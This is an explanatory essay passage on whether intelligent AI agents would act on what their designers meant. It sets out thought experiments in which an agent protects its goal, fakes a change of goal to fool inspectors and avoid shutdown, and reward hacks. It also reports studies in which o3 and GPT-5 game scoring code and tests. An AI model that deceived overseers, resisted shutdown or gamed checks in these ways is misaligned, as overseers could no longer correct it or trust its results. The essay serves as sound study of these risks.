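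His opponent compared the machine to a judge who must apply detailed regulations on the curvature of bananas. The judge may know exactly what the lawmakers intended and see that their wording doesn't achieve it. If his job is to apply the wording, becoming more intelligent will make him better at applying it. Real courts often interpret a statute according to its purpose, but they do so because their legal system allows or requires it, and two equally intelligent judges can work under different rules.

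In another reply, a defender of Loosemore asked the critics to meet their own standard. Suppose an intelligent being reads an instruction. Its final goal might be to interpret the instruction correctly, or to interpret and follow it correctly, or to interpret *that* goal correctly, and so on without end. The critics, the defender argued, keep appealing to some deeper level that makes the machine settle on a perverse reading. Unless such a level exists, a machine that can interpret well would do so at every level.

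Every machine must at some point stop interpreting instructions and simply run, including the well-behaved interpreter that Loosemore's defenders have in mind. For the smile-counter, that point is the code that adds up smiles. The reply does succeed against writers who describe a machine that takes its orders in English without explaining why it interprets them so oddly.

### Would the agent rewrite its own goal?

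Suppose the smile-counter can edit its own code, and it considers replacing its utility function with one that values its designers' approval. It can only compare the two options by the function it has now, which counts smiles. If it keeps that function, it will carry out Tile and produce 1,000,000 smiles. If it switches, it will choose Help and produce 50, so it keeps the function it has.

An agent that already scores outcomes by approval makes the same comparison and stays as it is:

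| Present goal | Result of keeping it | Result of adopting the other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 1,000,000 smiles | 50 smiles |
| Approval | 10 approval | −100 approval |

The reasoning does not depend on these figures. Let $a_U$ be the action that scores highest according to a function $U$, and $a_V$ the action that scores highest according to some other function $V$. Then, whatever $V$ is,

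$$U(a_U) \geq U(a_V)$$

because $a_U$ is by definition the best available action as $U$ measures it. An agent with the function $U$ that switched to $V$ would go on to do $a_V$, and could only lose by it or break even. Kruel's opponent illustrated this with a killer robot that comes out as a pacifist because someone flipped a sign in its code. Telling it that it was supposed to destroy the village would not turn it into a killer, at any level of ability.

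The same reasoning would stop a benevolent machine from arguing itself out of benevolence, which its designers would welcome. But because this rule of choice preserves whichever goal an agent already has, whether smiles or approval, it gives no reason to prefer one goal over the other.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) state the general rule that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects this to make it better off as measured by its current function. Most of the paper is about cases in which the change does make it better off. They argue that such cases arise because other people sometimes react to the function itself. For example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner may threaten to shoot the agent, and then destroy everything it values, unless it really changes what it wants. The inequality above seems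 to rule out such cases because the agent could keep its old function and behave as if it had a different one, but that would not satisfy the villain.

### When rewriting pays

Designers can play the villain's part. Say they can inspect the smile-counter's utility function, and there is a probability $q$ that they will shut it down if it keeps the function, in which case it produces no smiles. If it rewrites itself, they will certainly leave it running, and it will choose Help. Rewriting wins when

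$$(1 - q) \times 1{,}000{,}000 < 50$$

which means that $q$ has to be greater than 99.995%. If there is even a one in 10,000 chance that they will not pull the plug, the agent expects 100 smiles from keeping its function and only 50 from changing it.

The threshold depends on what the agent could achieve if nobody stopped it. If Tile would yield only 100 smiles, a chance of shutdown above 50% would be enough to make the agent conform. If it would yield 1,000, the chance would have to be above 95%. The more an agent could gain by pursuing its own goal, the more likely shutdown has to be, so this reason for conforming is weakest in the cases where designers would most want the agent to conform.

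The calculation also depends on whether the designers can see the agent's utility function. If they could see only its behaviour, the smile-counter could choose Help for now and keep its goal. Even with inspections, it might pretend to change. If a failed pretence leads to shutdown and the agent expects to reach Tile after fooling its inspectors, it would rather pretend than change unless its chance of fooling them is below one in 20,000.

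Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip-maximising AI whose programmers discover that it has made itself about as intelligent as a human being. They ask it what could be done to calm their fears. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and they would probably realise this. It also considers faking a change, but judges that they are too likely to catch it. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. Later, to reassure everyone else, it changes the weights to a third each for paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it eventually becomes powerful enough to do so.

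Unlike an agent that merely obeys, one that really rewrites its utility function has a new final goal, which can outlast the threat. Either way, the original reason to conform came from the threat and the agent's wish for smiles or paperclips. An equally rational agent with nothing to fear would have no such reason. If a blackmailer held the switch, the agent would have the same reason to do what the blackmailer wanted.

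The conversion may also be incomplete. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by each changing its utility function to give equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. Giving in is worthwhile by their new utility functions, so the former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips. To avoid this, it should have included a provision in the first change ruling out later changes that would be worse by its original goal. A careful smile-counter would want a similar provision when it adopted its designers' aims, but designers who found that provision would have less reason to trust the conversion.

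In most of the paper's other cases, the new goal has nothing to do with designers. An agent may promise to reward Alice for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, it has no reason to reward her, and if she foresees this, she won't be nice. The agent would do better to give itself a visible dislike of breaking its word. In another case, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes itself so that it cannot bear to receive less than 80%, the other will probably settle for $20, but if both make this change, neither will get anything. Finally, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might give itself a strong aversion to green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to torment it, which would increase the total number of paperclips.

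These agents' eventual goals depend on which other agents exist and how powerful they are. An AI that quickly became the most powerful thing in existence would probably not change its goal at all. If many evenly matched AIs were competing for the resources they needed to survive, each might give up almost everything it originally cared about to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy. Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis fails if it means that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept a weaker version, in which almost any given combination is possible in some environment, and say their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the dangers of AI.

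Some final goals are unstable even without outside pressure. Bostrom made an exception to his orthogonality thesis for a superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid, since it would presumably not stay superintelligent for long. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discusses such self-referential contradictions as one of four criticisms of the standard theory of AI goals. He concludes that the criticisms call for caution about the theory's predictions but are "far from conclusive". They do not show that the conformity goal can be derived from an agent's own utility function. The goal of counting smiles is not unstable in this way, because it does not refer to the agent. A goal such as "have whatever final goal my designers intended" does refer to the agent and would make it rewrite itself, but this is just the conformity goal reworded.

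An agent's goal can also stop making sense because of what the agent learns. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven and then discovers that there is no heaven. This is closer to what Hibbard and Loosemore had in mind, since better knowledge undermines the goal without any threat. But smiles do exist, and an agent that learns more about them can still count them. Even the AI that discovered there is no heaven would need some further reason to adopt its designers' wishes as its new goal.

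### Does "its own goals" assume too much?

Kruel's opponent called it a tautology that an agent is bound only by its own goals. But a tautology cannot predict what a machine will do. If the claim is used to predict that machines will never adopt their designers' intentions, it must contain an assumption that has not yet been justified.

Whether the tautology that an agent never departs from its own goals rules anything out depends on what "goal" means. On a very loose definition, an agent's goal is any utility function that fits its behaviour. Such a function always exists, because we can assign a utility of 1 to the course of events in which the agent does everything it will in fact do, and 0 to every other. The agent is then a perfect maximiser. The same construction works for a falling rock. It also works for a machine that counts smiles until Tuesday, then has a long talk with its designers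 and chooses Help from then on. That machine never departs from its own goals in the loose sense, yet it does just what Loosemore said a superintelligence would do. On this definition, the tautology is true but rules out no behaviour.

People who argued over Loosemore's essay in 2015 saw the difficulty. One observed that if a paperclip-making program crashes, the crash follows from its code, but nobody concludes that the program wanted to crash. Another granted that Google Maps technically has a utility function, which favours shorter routes, but said nobody needs to worry that it will blackmail a president into building a road, because its programmers could specify exactly what they wanted. The usual warnings about utility functions concern a much narrower class of machines than the definition covers.

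*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that people talk about goals because, when they don't understand how a system works, they can predict it only by asking what something trying to reach the goal would do. Once they understand the mechanism, they can make better predictions, including predictions of failure. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. Anyone who knows this can guess, as they could not from its goal of winning alone, that it will cope badly with tactics that never came up in self-play, such as an opponent who stands still to turn invisible.

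On a stricter definition, a goal is a distinct part of the agent that steers everything else and that nothing else can alter. The claim that an agent is bound by its own goals is then substantive rather than a tautology. In the 2022 essay *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should assume that an AI would have this structure. A capable AI would have many abilities, such as inferring people's mental states or finding simple hypotheses to explain what it observes, each with its own subgoal. Its success at any task would depend on these abilities. Yet on the standard picture, a fixed final goal surrounds them like a wrapper and controls them, and nothing the AI learns by using them can change that goal.

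The self-modification calculation relies on this picture because it assumes that the agent evaluates every option, including changes to itself, with a single function that stays constant during the comparison. It therefore shows that an agent with a wrapper will protect its goal, which the essay accepts, but it gives no reason to expect that a real AI will have a wrapper.

Human beings do not obviously have a fixed final goal. Kruel pointed out that people lose their religion and take drugs that alter their basic drives. A participant in the thread answered that a religion is not a final goal, and that anyone who wants to change a goal must be acting on a deeper, truly final one. This reply can make the theory impossible to refute, because any goal that changes can be said not to have been final. Miller and colleagues reason similarly about wireheading, in which an AI tampers with the internal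 meter that records its progress instead of making progress. They conclude that the AI's final goal was always a high reading on the meter. They may well be right, but someone would have to examine how the machine makes its choices to confirm it, because it is always possible to relabel the goal afterwards. Kruel's opponent even allowed that people might not currently be able to have fixed final goals, which means that his tautology did not apply to agents in general.

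A reader who answered *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* proposed that real learning systems have something closer to a spread of possible goals. Which goal guides the system depends heavily on the situation, and the spread shifts as the system meets new situations. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a long report on whether AIs might scheme against their trainers, calls having fixed goals "clean" goal-directedness and having a shifting spread "messy" goal-directedness, and treats it as an open question which kind training produces.

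*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that greedy optimisation, which improves an agent step by step according to its score, should eventually turn an agent with a mix of goals into one that maximises a single goal and sacrifices everything else to it. Any goal other than the one the score measures will sooner or later distract the agent and lower its score, and training will weaken that goal in proportion to the loss. The agent will also lose points whenever it misses a chance to serve the measured goal.

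This is a proper argument for a fixed goal and not just a definition, but it depends heavily on "sooner or later". A distracting goal that never lowers the agent's score during training will survive it. Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't support the conformity goal, because training favours whatever the score measures. If designers reward smiles, training should produce an agent that pursues smiles more single-mindedly.

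So the counter-charge is fair, because critics who treat the agent's fixed goal as a matter of logic are assuming a particular design. Without that assumption, the smile-counter's goal may change, but it need not change to what its designers intended. That would require information about their intentions to have some special influence on the agent.

Some of Loosemore's defenders think an AI would naturally revise its goals to fit its knowledge. One of them argued that walling off an AI's goals from its knowledge would be like building a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button on the dashboard, which is possible but takes extra work that nobody has a reason to do. A sceptic answered that no wall is needed, because facts, such as how people normally use strawberries, don't change an agent's goals unless something in the agent makes it care about them. The sceptic also wondered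 how a machine that did revise its goals this way would know where to stop. It might refuse to help anyone cure ageing because immortality contradicts everything it has learned about death.

An agent with unsettled goals might at least be open to persuasion. The essay on fixed goals raises the possibility of an AI that is morally uncertain, as the essay's author is, and can be persuaded. The reader who proposed the shifting spread of goals thought that AIs trained on complex rewards would be morally uncertain by default, but was less confident that people could persuade an AI much more intelligent than themselves. And an agent that anyone can persuade will not necessarily adopt its designers' view, since other people will probably talk to it too.

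## Can an agent be highly capable and still not act on what its designer meant?

An agent can be rational in theory even if nobody could build it. Engineers who got the smile-counter's goal so wrong might have got everything else wrong too, in which case the system would fail harmlessly. Loosemore fell back on this argument when he granted that a system that simply followed its goal engine would not care about human intentions. Kruel gave a fuller version in the discussion under Bensinger's 2013 post.

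### Kruel's ten steps

Kruel has in mind a *seed AI*, a first program that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Slightly condensed, his argument runs:

1. A seed AI that succeeds at this is a very small target, with little margin for error.
2. Systems that people design do not come to behave intelligently by accident.
3. So an AI will be able to outsmart people only if people intend it to and succeed in encoding that intention.
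4. Intelligence is useful because it lets a system hit smaller targets in larger and less structured spaces.
5. Taking over the world would mean hitting a great many such targets.
6. Whatever other minds are possible, the first general AIs will almost all be ones that people designed.
7. So what they are meant to do will very likely come from people.
8. It is easier to build an AI that applies its intelligence to everything than one that applies it selectively.
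9. So an AI able to take over the world will very likely not be confused about what it is meant to do, unless its makers meant it to be.
10. So almost the only dangerous AIs that people design will be those that malicious people make dangerous on purpose.

Kruel supported the second step by saying that Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics, will not casually prove the Riemann hypothesis if nobody programmed it to. He supported the eighth by saying that getting exact meaning out of vague wording is a large part of general intelligence. To misread its task, he argued, an AI would have to fail to use that ability in just one place, and its makers would have to do extra work to cause that failure. He also noted that a compiler needs exact input, while Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can handle loosely worded requests. He expected people's instructions to need less and less precision as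 software became more intelligent.

The argument is most persuasive as a question about the designers. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to solve many hard problems correctly, and its designers would have to make it capable of that. Kruel asked how they could succeed at all of this and get only the goal wrong.

A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts a number on this. Suppose someone has no idea how reliable the designers are, so that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely, and then sees them succeed at $N$ tasks in a row. The probability that they fail at the next one is

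$$\frac{1}{N+2}$$

After 1,000 successes, the estimated chance of failing the next task is about 0.1%. If installing the right goal is just another task of the same sort, a machine competent enough to be dangerous is very unlikely to have the wrong goal.

### Instructions and objectives

In Kruel's hotel example, the machine has to choose a size that the instruction leaves open. He gives a similar example in a note to the ten steps, where the machine has to make a chair and must either already know its size and material or pick them from an infinite set of possibilities. If its makers kept it from using its intelligence for this, he said, it would either do nothing or still be deciding at the heat death of the universe, and so would be no threat to anyone.

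This is right about a sentence that serves as an *instruction*, as in the hotel example. The agent interprets an instruction and works out what to do about it in light of a goal it already has. But a sentence can also serve as an *objective*, in which case the sentence, or the code somebody wrote to stand for it, ranks the outcomes.

| | "Build a hotel" as an instruction | "Build a hotel" as an objective |
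|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | In what the agent reads | In what scores the outcomes |
| What settles the hotel's size | The agent's best guess at what the speaker wants | Whichever size scores highest |
| Effect of learning that guests must fit inside | The plan changes | None, unless the score depends on guests |

An instruction affects an agent only if the agent has an objective that gives it a reason to respond. That objective might be to do what the speaker wants, in which case the agent will fill in what the instruction leaves out, as Kruel expected. It might also be to avoid being switched off, in which case the agent obeys only as a means to that end.

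The smile-counter's designer gave it a scoring rule, not the instruction "make people happy." That rule already ranks Tile above Help, so the agent isn't left with infinite possibilities and no way to choose among them.

Kruel's ninth step is therefore true of the smile-counter, which understands what it is meant to do. The tenth step needs a further assumption. Kruel came close to saying so when he accepted that his conclusion would not follow if the AI did not "care" to learn what it was meant to do, though he saw good reasons for an AI made by people to care.

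Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of a machine whose task is to paint all cars pink. The machine could get this wrong by covering the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, by painting everything pink in case it might be a car, or by using cheaper white paint under a pink light. Designers have to identify the goal to the machine in a way that also orients it on achieving that goal. A machine that could correctly identify cars and pink paint would meet only half of that requirement.

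### Bensinger's replies

Bensinger answered that a superintelligence would understand its makers, probably better than they understand themselves. But this understanding would be part of its model of the world, and being intelligent doesn't tie an agent's final goals to any particular part of that model. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) traces the point to David Hume, who in 1739 noticed writers sliding from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. In modern terms, according to the essay, an agent's utility function contains information that its beliefs do not.

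Bensinger argued that programmers can't solve this problem just by telling the machine to replace its values with better ones once it is intelligent enough to understand what "better" means. They would have to put that instruction into the seed, which is not yet a superintelligence. The seed cannot understand "start understanding the true meaning of my sentences" until it already understands a good deal about meaning. The programmers would therefore have to give it criteria for recognising the values it should move towards, and if the criteria were slightly off, it would move towards different values. It would eventually be able to see the mistake, but by then it would be acting on the wrong criteria.

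Bensinger considered three ways of writing the seed. Programmers could solve the general problem of what sentences mean and have the AI obey them, solve the general problem of what it is to prefer something and have the AI satisfy people's preferences, or work out human preferences themselves and write those in. People who share Kruel's view favour the first way because a superintelligence would be so good at language. Bensinger doubted that it was the easiest, since meaning might be ten thousand separate problems, or might be impossible to capture without first understanding human values. Even an AI that understood every command could carry it out badly, because a responsible answer to a request depends on aims that the speaker leaves unstated. He allowed that someone might find code that makes an AI care about its programmers' true intentions, but said that finding it would amount to solving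 the original problem.

Kruel's best question, which none of this answers, was why designers would fail at the goal when they succeed at everything else. Bensinger replied that a device can do some of what its makers intended and not the rest. Kruel had claimed that ordinary software generally fails in ways that harm its own functioning, as when a self-driving car halts or crashes. Another commenter gave the counterexample of a spreadsheet whose arithmetic is off in a distant binary digit, so that it gives wrong answers but otherwise runs perfectly well.

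Bensinger also thought that the two kinds of success come about differently. When a program reasons badly, its predictions fail, and its makers can use those failures to improve it. It is much harder to arrange for events to reveal that a program's answers to ethical dilemmas are getting worse.

This undermines the calculation from Laplace's rule, which treats the goal as one more task like the others. Suppose designers get any given part right at the first attempt only half the time. They test 1,000 capabilities and keep fixing whatever fails until all 1,000 work. If a wrong goal doesn't affect the results of those tests, the goal still has a 50% chance of being wrong. The 1,000 successes came from repeated testing and fixing, so they provide very little evidence of the designers' skill at tasks they did not test.

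The reply is also limited, because most wrong goals would show up in testing. A machine that wanted to stack bricks, for example, would be an obviously bad assistant. The goals that get through are those that look right while the agent is weak. Yudkowsky described one in a comment on the same post. In his example, people train an AI with a reward button, which works well as long as the AI cannot outwit whoever presses it. As the AI approaches human ability, it gains a reason to claim that the training has made it moral. Once it is far more capable, it turns all the matter it can get into circuitry for rewarding itself.

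Kruel's side also argued that a superintelligence would have to care about having accurate beliefs and making successful plans to work at all, so making it care about doing what people mean should be no harder. But the smile-counter needs accurate beliefs because it will get fewer smiles without them. Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any final goal, while doing what one's designers meant is useful for far fewer. Bensinger accepted that it is fairly easy to make an AI care about something, but said the difficulty was making it care about the right thing.

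### Does this depend on a sudden jump?

Kruel then said that each generation of software has been better than the last at understanding and doing what people mean, and that his critics expected this to continue until software became superhumanly good at understanding people but catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing what they meant. He asked them to say when this change would happen. In a mock derivation of their view, he labeled the step before the change "Magic happens". He guessed that they would explain this step as a sudden transition from narrow programs to a seed AI that quickly makes itself superhuman. He did not believe in such a transition, but wrote that he would fully agree with them about the risks if he did.

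This is a serious objection to Bensinger's argument about the seed. He assumes that the programmers must fix the goal before any machine understands it. If progress is gradual, machines will understand people well for some time before they are powerful enough to be dangerous. Designers could use those machines to help state the goal for the next ones, and could correct their mistakes. One commenter suggested much the same to Bensinger at the time, proposing that an AI that cared only approximately about its user's intentions, and was kept from improving itself too fast, could help work out how to control its successors.

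The other replies don't depend on a sudden jump in capability. The distinction between beliefs and goals holds however fast machines improve. The point about testing also holds, because a smile-counter too weak to carry out Tile will behave well no matter how many generations of improvement came before it. The trend of good behavior is evidence of the right goal only if some machines along the way had a real chance to gain by misbehaving.

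More capable systems may also be harder to direct. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, argues that greater capability increases the harm a misaligned system could do, and that more capable systems will likely be harder to align than current ones. Bensinger had argued that the more powerful a system is, the better it must grasp human values to be safe. A can-opener needs no such grasp, a person needs a fair amount, and a superintelligence would need more still. On this view, software could get better each year at doing what people mean and still fall further short of what safety requires, because its power would also be growing.

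Kruel returned to the argument in 2014, in the discussion under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He said that the whole idea of AI is to get a program to do what people mean without their spelling out every detail. A critic answered that the simplest mathematical models of general intelligence are nothing like that. One of them is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its equations have no term for peace, freedom or anything else that people want, and the critic thought researchers would find such agents first because they are simple. Kruel replied that he would tend to agree with the pessimists if anything as simple as AIXI could lead to a practical general AI, but he didn't think it could.

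In the same exchange, he made a concession that has become more important than he could have expected. His claim that unintended behaviour is chaotic, and therefore harmless, applied only to systems that people design piece by piece. If general AI came instead from an evolutionary process, or from engineers imitating the brain, he could see how it might be both unfriendly and capable.

### What language models changed

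Today's leading systems are built around language models, which developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Their abilities come from an automatic procedure that makes vast numbers of small adjustments and keeps the ones that improve a score, not from developers writing out each ability. This makes them much closer to the evolved systems in Kruel's concession than to Mathematica. The second of his ten steps therefore does not cover them, and without that step his argument gives no reason to think that a capable system must be capable in exactly the ways its makers intended.

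Events otherwise supported Kruel. Language models could follow loosely worded requests long before they could outdo people at most work, and anyone who typed "build a hotel" into one in 2023 would have received sensible questions about the site and the budget. The period in which machines understand people but cannot overpower them did occur, and it has lasted for years. One later critic of Bensinger's post complained that it assumed a utility function written by hand, and so does not apply to language models at all. The critic added that people cited the post as if it showed that an AI would very likely pursue the wrong goal, when it showed only that one might. The point about likelihood is fair, because showing that intelligence does not guarantee the right goal does not establish how often training will produce it.

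Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the pessimists had not taken all this into account. Older writings had stressed how hard it would be for designers to write an explicit function that ranks outcomes as people would, which the man with the Outcome Pump needed and didn't have. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, could judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people can, and designers could consult it at any time. In his LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett concluded that designers now had most of such a function, and that people who had counted its absence as a major difficulty should be less worried than before. The post is easy to misread as a claim that an AI which understands human values will follow them, but Barnett expressly denied saying that. He also denied that Yudkowsky's institute had ever expected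 a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky replied, much as in his later note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, that the hard part was getting human wishes into the machine's preferences, not its predictions. He compared progress on the predictions to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Bensinger said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had foreseen AI becoming so good at language so early, and that this had changed some of their views about how AI would develop. But he denied that poor language skills had ever been a major reason they thought the problem was hard. Even if the Outcome Pump came with an excellent conversationalist, its user would still need to get the right content into its goals.

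Both replies are convincing against the misreading, but less so against Barnett, who had already granted that predicting differs from preferring. He argued that a judge designers can consult is more useful to them than knowledge only a finished superintelligence has. Bensinger's own argument about the seed supports him. Bensinger wrote in 2013 that programmers could not ask a superintelligence how to write its own seed, but by 2023 they had a system they could ask, though it was not a superintelligence.

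### Using a good judge as the goal

Suppose designers apply Barnett's suggestion in the most direct way, by replacing the smile column with a language model's scores. The model would give Tile a very low score, so the agent would choose Help. A problem arises when the agent can search through a great many other plans for the one with the highest score.

The essay on siren worlds analyzed this problem nearly a decade before Barnett's post. It describes a search in which people inspect possible futures and pick the best. Any method of inspection is far simpler than a whole future, so some terrible futures will pass. Other futures may hide nothing and simply be extremely good at pleasing an inspector. People in a really good future would not spend their time proving to onlookers that they were happy, so such a future tends to lose to one in which every detail is there to impress.

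The harder an agent searches, the more the judge's errors matter, even if the errors stay the same. Suppose one plan in a billion misleads the judge into scoring it above every honest plan. If the agent considers 1,000 plans chosen at random, the chance that any of them is misleading is about one in a million, so the best-scoring plan is almost certainly what it seems. If it considers a trillion, about a thousand will be misleading, and one of those will get the highest score.

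The essay's remedies all involve searching less. An agent could take the first plan the judge accepts, or choose only among the results of realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give about 33 million futures. If one future in a billion is a trick, the chance that any of these is a trick is around 3%, provided that none of the choices hands control to something trying to please the judge. A judge of GPT-4's quality might be quite safe for an agent that works this way. So Barnett's function would help designers who limit how much their agents search, but it would be a poor final goal for a powerful maximiser.

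Designers with a perfect description of what people want would also need a way to make a system pursue it. *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* describes the likely product of present methods as a pile of messily connected parts, whose eventual behaviour depends on how it resolves the tensions between them. It has nothing like a stable "goal slot", and giving it one would take a deep understanding of how minds work that its makers are unlikely to have.

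### Does understanding make the goal easier to instil?

Training might get an AI to act on what its designer meant, and the AI's understanding could make that training easier. A system that didn't understand what its users meant would have to acquire both the understanding and the motive. A language model already has the understanding, so training only has to connect it to the model's behavior. This is probably the best version of Kruel's hope, because in this version people have to instil a concern for the designer's intention, and intelligence only makes that easier.

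A system able to represent what its designers meant can also represent what will get a good rating. Suppose the raters make mistakes in 100 of 10,000 training cases. A system that aims at the intention and a system that aims at the rating behave identically in the other 9,900. In the 100, the first does the right thing and loses marks, while the second gives the raters what they mistakenly prefer. The feedback therefore never rewards aiming at the intention more than aiming at the rating, and sometimes rewards it less. Designers can reduce the number of mistakes by checking ratings more carefully, but this only brings the two systems' scores closer together.

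That doesn't settle which goal training will produce. The result also depends on which of the two is simpler for the system to learn and on what it absorbed from the text it read beforehand, which is full of people trying to do what others meant. *MIRI's The Problem hinges on diagnostic dilution* responds to a statement that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2025, and a commenter in the discussion under it used an example very close to Kruel's hotel. The commenter said that an AI already directed to build football stadiums, and nothing more, would be fine. But developers get a more or less random draw from all the systems that look, in training, sufficiently like one that just builds stadiums, rather than an AI they specified. The commenter thought that specifying which obstacles the AI should deal with might be manageable for a stadium but extremely hard for a task no human has ever carried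 out, such as eliminating all diseases.

The weak point in the commenter's argument is "more or less random". Training does not draw evenly from all the systems that would pass, just as a child who hears a few thousand sentences does not pick at random from all the grammars that fit them. If training leans heavily towards systems that do what people meant, the commenter's worry shrinks, but nobody has yet shown from theory which way it leans. The question still matters in practice to people who use AI agents. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) warns that an agent asked to schedule a meeting might snoop for a password to get at the calendar, and that one asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. An agent that did either could very likely explain, if asked, why this was not what the user had in mind.

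## What do today's AI systems do when they know what was intended?

An agent may be able to explain what its user intended and still not act on it. One that snooped for a password to reach someone's calendar could probably explain why its user would object. Researchers can test for this by giving a system a task on which it scores higher by doing something its users plainly do not want. Programming provides many such tasks, because programmers check code with automatic tests, and code can pass a test without doing its job. Developers also use test results as scores when they train models, so the tests play much the same role as the smile column in Help and Tile. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing in a way its makers did not intend.

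Early cases of reward hacking are little help in answering this question. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing. Unlike a language model, it had no concept of a race, so it could hardly have known what its makers wanted.

### What o3 said about its own conduct

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains the best-known evidence that a model can recognise what was intended and still do something else. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a range of tasks in software development and AI research. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code worked out the correct answer in advance, compared the program's output with it, and timed the program. o3 wrote a program that searched the running scoring code for the answer,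 returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate.

METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its reward hacking was what the user wanted, so its answer here was not automatic. On those other tasks, it may simply have misunderstood the user.

The question came after the plan, so the answers show that o3 could recognise the departure from the user's wishes, but not that it considered those wishes while planning. The working notes that reasoning models write before they answer give some evidence about what they consider at that stage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for Yudkowsky's institute, reproduces notes from OpenAI models in training. In one, a model finds a way to skip the work that a test is supposed to check and ends with "Let's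 hack."

METR also tried telling o3 more plainly what it wanted, this time in a task to speed up a script for training language models. METR ran o3 20 times with each of five prompts and counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to reward hack.

| Added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to reward hack (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
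| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the script will help Alzheimer's research | 14 |

o3 planned to reward hack most often when asked to use intended methods, but this is weak evidence that the request backfired. Even if the wording made no difference, two such groups would differ by three or more runs about a third of the time by chance. There is stronger evidence that o3 planned to reward hack in most runs under every wording. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell the Alzheimer's story was contrived.

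o3 did not behave like this all the time. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on a broad set of software tasks, though it may have missed some. On a set of research-engineering tasks the rate was more than 43 times higher, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, however, such as starting the clock late.

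### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) detected departures from what was intended without asking models about their motives. They took existing programming tasks and altered the tests so that no honest solution could pass. For example, if a specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require the function to reject 7. In one version of each task they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification and, if a test conflicted with it, to stop and explain the problem, so a model that passed the tests had disobeyed its instructions.

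The version with one changed answer and the version with contradictory tests each had 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer. In one repair, GPT-5 created an object that the computer would treat as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both succeeded.

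Passing the tests does not prove that the model noticed the conflict. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 said that one of its changes preserved compatibility with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation when a model builds an object that compares as equal to everything.

Wording mattered much more in this experiment than in METR's. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% as the instructions became stricter, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. Part of this drop is unrelated to obedience. The loosest prompt told models to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that went with the tests was still doing half of what the prompt asked. On the software repairs, a strict prompt made the priority just as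 clear but helped far less. GPT-5's rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

Letting the models hand a task back to a person had a larger effect. GPT-5's rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A smile-counter would ignore such an option, because handing back the task produces no smiles. Passing the tests therefore does not seem to have been GPT-5's overriding goal. It behaved more like an employee who would fake a report rather than hand in nothing, but would readily say the task can't be done if given a way to do so.

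### Newer models

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could do honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one task, they had to predict a number for each row of a table. The rows came from a limited set of sources, such as users or devices, and each source's numbers were shifted up or down by a random amount. An agent could learn the general pattern in the data, or it could get a better score by looking up other rows from the same source. The lookup was useless on a hidden table, where the rows came from new sources.

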